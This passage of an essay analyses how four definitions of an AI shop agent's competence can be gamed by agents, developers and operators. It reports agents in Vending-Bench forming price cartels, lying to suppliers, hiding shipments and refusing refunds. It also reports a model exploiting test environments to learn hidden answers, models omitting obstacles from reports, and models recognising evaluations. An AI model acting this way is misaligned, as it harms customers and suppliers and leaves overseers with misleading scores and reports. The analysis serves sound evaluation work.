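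A proper test would put many agents in similar roles, record all four measures for the first eight weeks, and compare those measures with net value over the following six months. At 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 agents, and detecting one of 0.3 would take about 85. The agents would need to differ in model or setting, since copies of one model in identical shops might vary only by luck.

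The test should also measure whether an interval improves on predictions from early net value alone. I think the interval before an unrecoverable error is most likely to do so in roles where losses are rare but large, because eight weeks of accounts tend to miss those losses. But few agents would make such an error in eight weeks, so the researchers might have to use near misses or deliberately difficult situations instead.

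To test whether a definition predicts usefulness, operators would have to leave the bad agents running. If they replace the worst ones after eight weeks, the remaining agents will be more alike, and even a good predictor will appear weak. Andon Labs' shops are more informative than an ordinary business would be because the company is willing to keep losing money.

### One number or several

An owner deciding whether to keep or replace an agent has to weigh a longer interval against a lower income. Net value expresses this tradeoff in dollars. With four separate measures, she would still have to weigh them, probably by instinct, and a seller could advertise whichever one looked best. For example, Andon Market could truthfully claim five months without an unrecoverable error.

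But one owner's net value may be wrong for another. Consider a second agent with a gross value of $300 a day that needs help only once. With the same running cost and risk of error as the agent in the first example, it also nets $120:

| | Six interventions a day | One intervention a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value | $400 | $300 |
| Net value if an intervention costs $20 | $120 | $120 |
| Net value if an intervention costs $60 | −$120 | $80 |

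An owner whose time is worth three times as much should choose the second agent, but she couldn't know this from a published figure of $120. If the developer publishes the interval and the gross value, she can put in her own costs.

A single number also combines figures the owner knows well with figures she barely knows. In 200 days the first agent needs about 1,200 interventions, enough to estimate the cost of supervision to within about $7 a day. If she saw one unrecoverable error in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the mean time between errors runs from 36 days to more than 20 years. Her estimate of net value then ranges from a loss of $337 a day to a gain of $217, almost entirely because the error rate is so uncertain.

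A single number is easiest to justify when an owner is using her own prices to make a decision. A developer or benchmark maintainer doesn't know those prices, so they should publish each term separately, with its uncertainty.

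## How each definition can be gamed

An owner can game a measure without intending to. If she starts missing half of her agent's problems, the logged time between interventions doubles, even though the agent is no more useful.

The agent, its developer and its operator can each game a competence horizon. The agent chooses what to do and what to report. The developer trains the agent and decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The operator watches the agent, counts the events and puts a price on them. Their interests often coincide. For example, if an agent stops asking questions, its developer gets a better score and its operator gets fewer interruptions.

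### Why a target stops being a good measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If nobody ranks shop agents by intervention interval, a long interval is probably a sign of a good agent. Once owners use the interval to decide which agent to buy, developers have a reason to lengthen it in whatever way is easiest.

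A weaker version of the problem can occur without cheating. Suppose ten agents each have a true interval of 20 hours, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 hours. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 28 hours on average, so an owner who picks that agent and trusts its measurement will overestimate its interval by about 8 hours.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding work that an employer can measure draws effort away from work that the employer can't. Suppose a system administrator spends four hours a day answering requests from staff and four installing security updates. An hour on requests is worth $50 to the company and an hour on updates $100, so her day is worth $600. The company can easily count requests but not updates, and starts paying a bonus for each request. She moves all eight hours to requests,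 which doubles the count but reduces the value of her day to $400.

If we ignore measurement noise and the worker's dislike of risk, their model gives the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured duty as

b = B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ is the value of an hour on the measured duty, B₂ is the value of an hour on the other one, and k is how many hours the other duty loses for each hour the measured duty gains. If an extra hour on requests takes half an hour from updates, the best bonus is $50 − 0.5 × $100, or nothing. If it takes a full hour, the formula gives −$50, so the company should certainly not pay a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom offered this as one reason why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job.

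Training and instructions give an AI agent a target, much as a bonus does for an employee, and the agent has a limited number of tokens to use. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells each agent that only its final bank balance counts, so answering customers who want refunds is an unmeasured duty. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would save both money and tokens, with no clear penalty.

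### Fewer interventions on paper

The agent can lengthen the intervention interval by guessing when it should ask. It can also leave problems out of its reports, which matters if the owner's log depends on those reports. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

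An operator can game this measure at no expense. If the reviewers who caught six of ten needed interventions in the earlier example get bored and catch only three, the logged interval between interventions doubles to 100 hours, and the company also saves money on reviewing. Raising the limit above which orders need approval from $500 to $5,000 similarly lengthens the interval in any log that counts approvals.

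The developer can change what counts as an intervention. Annotators in Modgil's test agreed little better than chance about when an intervention was needed, so the developer could defend a wide range of counts for the same run.

California's reports on self-driving cars relied on a definition that companies could game. Under rules the state adopted in 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads had to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Each company therefore had to decide which takeovers safety had required.

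Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015. In that period, Google's drivers took control many thousands of times, mostly for routine reasons, and the company reported 341 disengagements. It also simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not acted, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 cases. This is close to the right test of whether an intervention was needed, but Google built the simulator and ran the test itself, so outsiders could not check the result.

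Apple's 2018 report showed about one disengagement every 1.1 miles. It also gave a separate count of "important" disengagements from July onwards, which happened about every 2,000 miles, and both figures could be accurate. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

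Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagement figures were a poor guide to whether a self-driving car was ready for the public, although Cruise's own figure was among the best. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports of failures in the driving system. Under the proposed rule, a company would gain less by telling its drivers to wait before taking over, but it would still decide what counts as a failure.

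### Errors that come late or fall on somebody else

The easiest way for an agent to avoid unrecoverable errors is to do very little. An idle agent in the original vending simulation would sell nothing, but it could pay its daily fee for 250 days without signing a bad contract or leaking a card number.

An agent can also make mistakes that take a long time to do damage. If it stops servicing the shop's freezers in October, it saves money for the rest of the year, and the freezers may not break down until February. An observer who stops watching in December records no unrecoverable error for the year.

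Other mistakes may never affect the owner. If the agent sells a faulty heater that burns down a customer's house, the customer may never recover the loss, and it may not appear in the shop's records unless the customer sues.

Developers can make the evidence look stronger by running many agents briefly. A thousand agents that each run for one day without an unrecoverable error supply 1,000 agent-days. If such an error is equally likely at any point in a run, this shows with 95% confidence that the mean time to an error is above 334 days, although no agent has worked for more than a day. If errors become more likely the longer an agent runs, as they would when its notes slowly fill with mistakes, the figure can't be used to predict how long an agent will stay competent.

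The operator can change the recovery budget after an error. When Risky lost its shop's licence in the invented example, the owner's recovery budget was four weeks and $2,000. If she had raised it to a year and $20,000 after seeing the damage, she could perhaps have called the error recoverable and reported a horizon of at least 52 weeks.

### A baseline that is easy to keep

Drift depends on a reference period, so whoever controls that period controls much of the result. Suppose a shop agent can sell 40 items a day but sells only 32 during its eight-week reference period, because its developer has told it to be cautious. The shop loses 448 sales as a result. Afterwards the agent can sell 40 a day for months and then fall back to 32, and the chart will show the fall as a return to normal.

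Making sales erratic during the reference period also works. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier used a slack of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. If the standard deviation in the reference period is 16 sales instead of 8, the slack and the threshold both double. When sales later return to their usual variation, the chart takes about 125 days to detect a fall in average sales from 40 to 32, compared with 10 before. A reference period that includes both a holiday rush and a week of empty shelves might have the same effect by accident, without changing the average.

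After start-up, the agent can keep a chart of its behaviour flat by never adapting. If it orders the same goods from the same supplier every Monday, the chart will show no change even when a cheaper supplier opens. The operator can game the chart even more simply, by recalculating the baseline after every slump and describing this as an update.

### Profit at other people's expense

Net value is harder to fake because the agent has to actually make the money. But in Andon Labs' simulations, agents made some of it at the expense of customers, suppliers and rivals.

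In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic, it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It made up competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed that the agents divide up products or set minimum prices.

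Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid them $655. The agents could email complaints to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

Later models have behaved in some of the same ways. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The competitor matched that price, which saved the agent 26%. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and wrote a policy of hiding them into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids treating poor memory as dishonesty, but it must also miss some lies.

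It is much less clear that misconduct explains the high scores:

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes and took part in cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
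| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully to suppliers |

A high score doesn't require lying, since the best model never lied. Andon Labs estimated that refusing refunds gained Opus 5 at most about $424 a run, which is small compared with final balances of several thousand dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and did about as well, finishing the Arena with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying a report by RuntimeWire. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance.

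Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned much less. It still fixed prices sometimes, but Andon Labs found no other deception or power-seeking of the kind it had seen in earlier models. The lower earnings seem to come from poor business decisions rather than from good conduct. Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept its prices high after sales had stopped.

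Bargaining may be an exception. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and one of its methods was inventing quotes. It is unknown how much of the difference came from the lies.

Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but did not perform better. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yet it finished behind both. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

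Comparing models can't show how much misconduct pays, because the models also differ in skill. A better test would run one model many times with its usual instructions and many times with an order to pay valid refunds and tell suppliers the truth. The difference in final balance would show how much misconduct earns that model.

The instructions may partly explain the lying, since the models were reportedly told to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. Some models also knew they were in a simulation, where lying may be closer to bluffing in a game than to ordinary dishonesty. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. But GPT-6 Astra topped the same leaderboard without lying, so the target didn't force models to lie. A real owner might well also tell an agent to maximise profit without listing everything it must not do.

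An operator choosing an agent can't tell from the score whether the agent lied. GPT-6 Sol finished close behind Astra, and their balances don't show that only one of them lied to its suppliers.

A milder way for the developer to raise net value is to publish the best of several settings. If three settings are equally good and each average has a standard error of $1,000, the highest average will overstate the true result by about $850 on average. Some differences between settings are real and worth reporting, such as Opus 4.8 doing much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". The operator can make her own accounts look better by leaving out the hours she spends checking the agent's work, or by comparing the agent with an unusually bad human manager.

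### Eleven hours or 270

Anyone who measures finished tasks also has to decide how to treat scores that an agent got by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

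| Treatment of cheating | Task time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same runs therefore give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting a cheat as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

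METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. So a developer could change the horizon without changing the model, by rewording the instructions or choosing the scoring rule. Vending-Bench 2 has the same problem, but it is less visible. When Opus 5.5 lied to get sodas for $1.00, the benchmark in effect counted the cheat as a success.

### Remedies and what they cost

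The cheapest remedy is to publish each measure next to a figure that gets worse when somebody games it:

| Measure | Publish it with |
|---|---|
| Intervention interval | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Time to first unrecoverable error | The amount of work the agent did |
| Drift | Net value compared with the best replacement |
| Net value | Refunds owed and not paid, and false statements to suppliers |

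An idle agent would then have a long error-free record next to sales of zero. But an agent often beats another on one figure and loses on the second, so the owner loses the simple ranking she probably wanted. Holmström and Milgrom's argument also still applies to anything the two figures don't measure. For example, an agent trained to keep sales up and refunds paid may put less effort into cleaning the machine.

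Audits can catch more, because the auditor can look for problems nobody thought to measure. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 weeks out of 52. An auditor who examines 5 weeks chosen at random has a 41% chance of catching at least one bad week, and examining 10 weeks raises the chance to 67%. If each audited week takes six hours at $30 an hour, the smaller audit costs $900 a year. The larger one costs $1,800, or about $35 a week, which is a lot for an agent that nets $148.

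The auditor should choose which weeks to audit after they have ended, so that the agent can't behave well only when someone is checking. thezvi notes that OpenAI reports GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. The auditor also needs bank statements and suppliers' invoices, because an agent that hides duplicate shipments won't list them in its notes.

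Audits may change an agent's conduct as well as detect it. When Opus 4.8 rejected a dishonest plan, its reason usually seemed to Andon Labs to be fear of the consequences rather than ethics. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If that's right, audits would also push misconduct towards whatever the auditor doesn't examine.

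Charging the agent's account for harm to other people addresses the problem directly. Refunds are easy to charge for because the amount owed is known. Deducting the $424 in refunds that Opus 5 owed from its $7,000 in the Arena would roughly double GPT-5.6 Sol's lead. Lies to suppliers are harder because someone has to estimate the price the agent would have got by bargaining honestly. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and then charged about 34% more for its main drinks. A fair charge for this would have to cover the customers who paid more and those who went without a drink.

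A benchmark's maintainer can make these deductions, but a shop owner has little reason to subtract money she gets to keep. Outside a simulation, the penalties will mostly come from courts, regulators and customers who don't return.

Hiding the end date prevents the agent from running down the stock in the last month. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", so models evidently prepare for the end. If a simulation has a 1 in 52 chance of stopping each week, it lasts a year on average and the agent can't predict which week will be the last. But about 18% of runs will end within 10 weeks and 13% will last more than two years, so the tester needs more runs to get an equally precise average. Andon Labs has instead moved towards disclosure and tells agents exactly how it will score them, which makes models easier to compare because none can do badly by misunderstanding the goal. Counting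 leftover stock at the price a new owner would pay would remove most of the incentive to run down stock while keeping the end date fixed.

An outside party could set the baseline, choose the recovery budget and decide which interventions were needed, all before the agent starts. This would prevent most of the ways developers and operators could game the definitions. It would also add a fee and some delay, and the outside party may depend on the company it is checking. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had received confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

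### Which definition is cheapest to game

| Order | Definition | Cheapest method | Who can use it | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Intervention interval | Look less often | Operator | Less than nothing, at first |
| 2 | Drift | Choose a poor or erratic reference period | Developer or operator | None, or a few weeks of lower sales |
| 3 | Time to first unrecoverable error | Do little, or stop watching early | Agent or developer | Lost sales, or a weaker claim |
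| 4 (hardest) | Net value per period | Take money from others, or leave out costs | Agent or operator | Risk of lawsuits and lost customers |

The intervention interval comes first because all three parties can lengthen it, and each benefits immediately. The operator can lengthen it just by skipping a tedious task.

Drift is nearly as easy to game, but mostly during the reference period. Once an outsider has fixed the baseline and the threshold, the agent can't easily hide a large fall in sales. Changing the baseline afterward leaves a record that an auditor can find.

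Unrecoverable errors are harder to conceal, because a shop that has lost its licence is plainly shut. People can still argue about when the error happened and what a rescue would have cost. The measure is also easy to inflate before any disaster occurs, because an agent that avoids all risk and one that is merely lucky have the same clean record.

An agent that raises net value dishonestly usually has to keep cheating people, and their complaints leave evidence. This also does more harm than gaming the other measures, because the extra profit may be money taken from the owner's customers, whereas an inflated intervention interval misleads the owner.

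This order assumes that the role has sales. A system administrator agent has none, so its net value depends on what the operator assumes an hour of outage would cost. An operator who wants to justify the purchase can choose a high figure, which can't be checked against a bank statement. In a role like that, net value is about as easy to game as the intervention interval.
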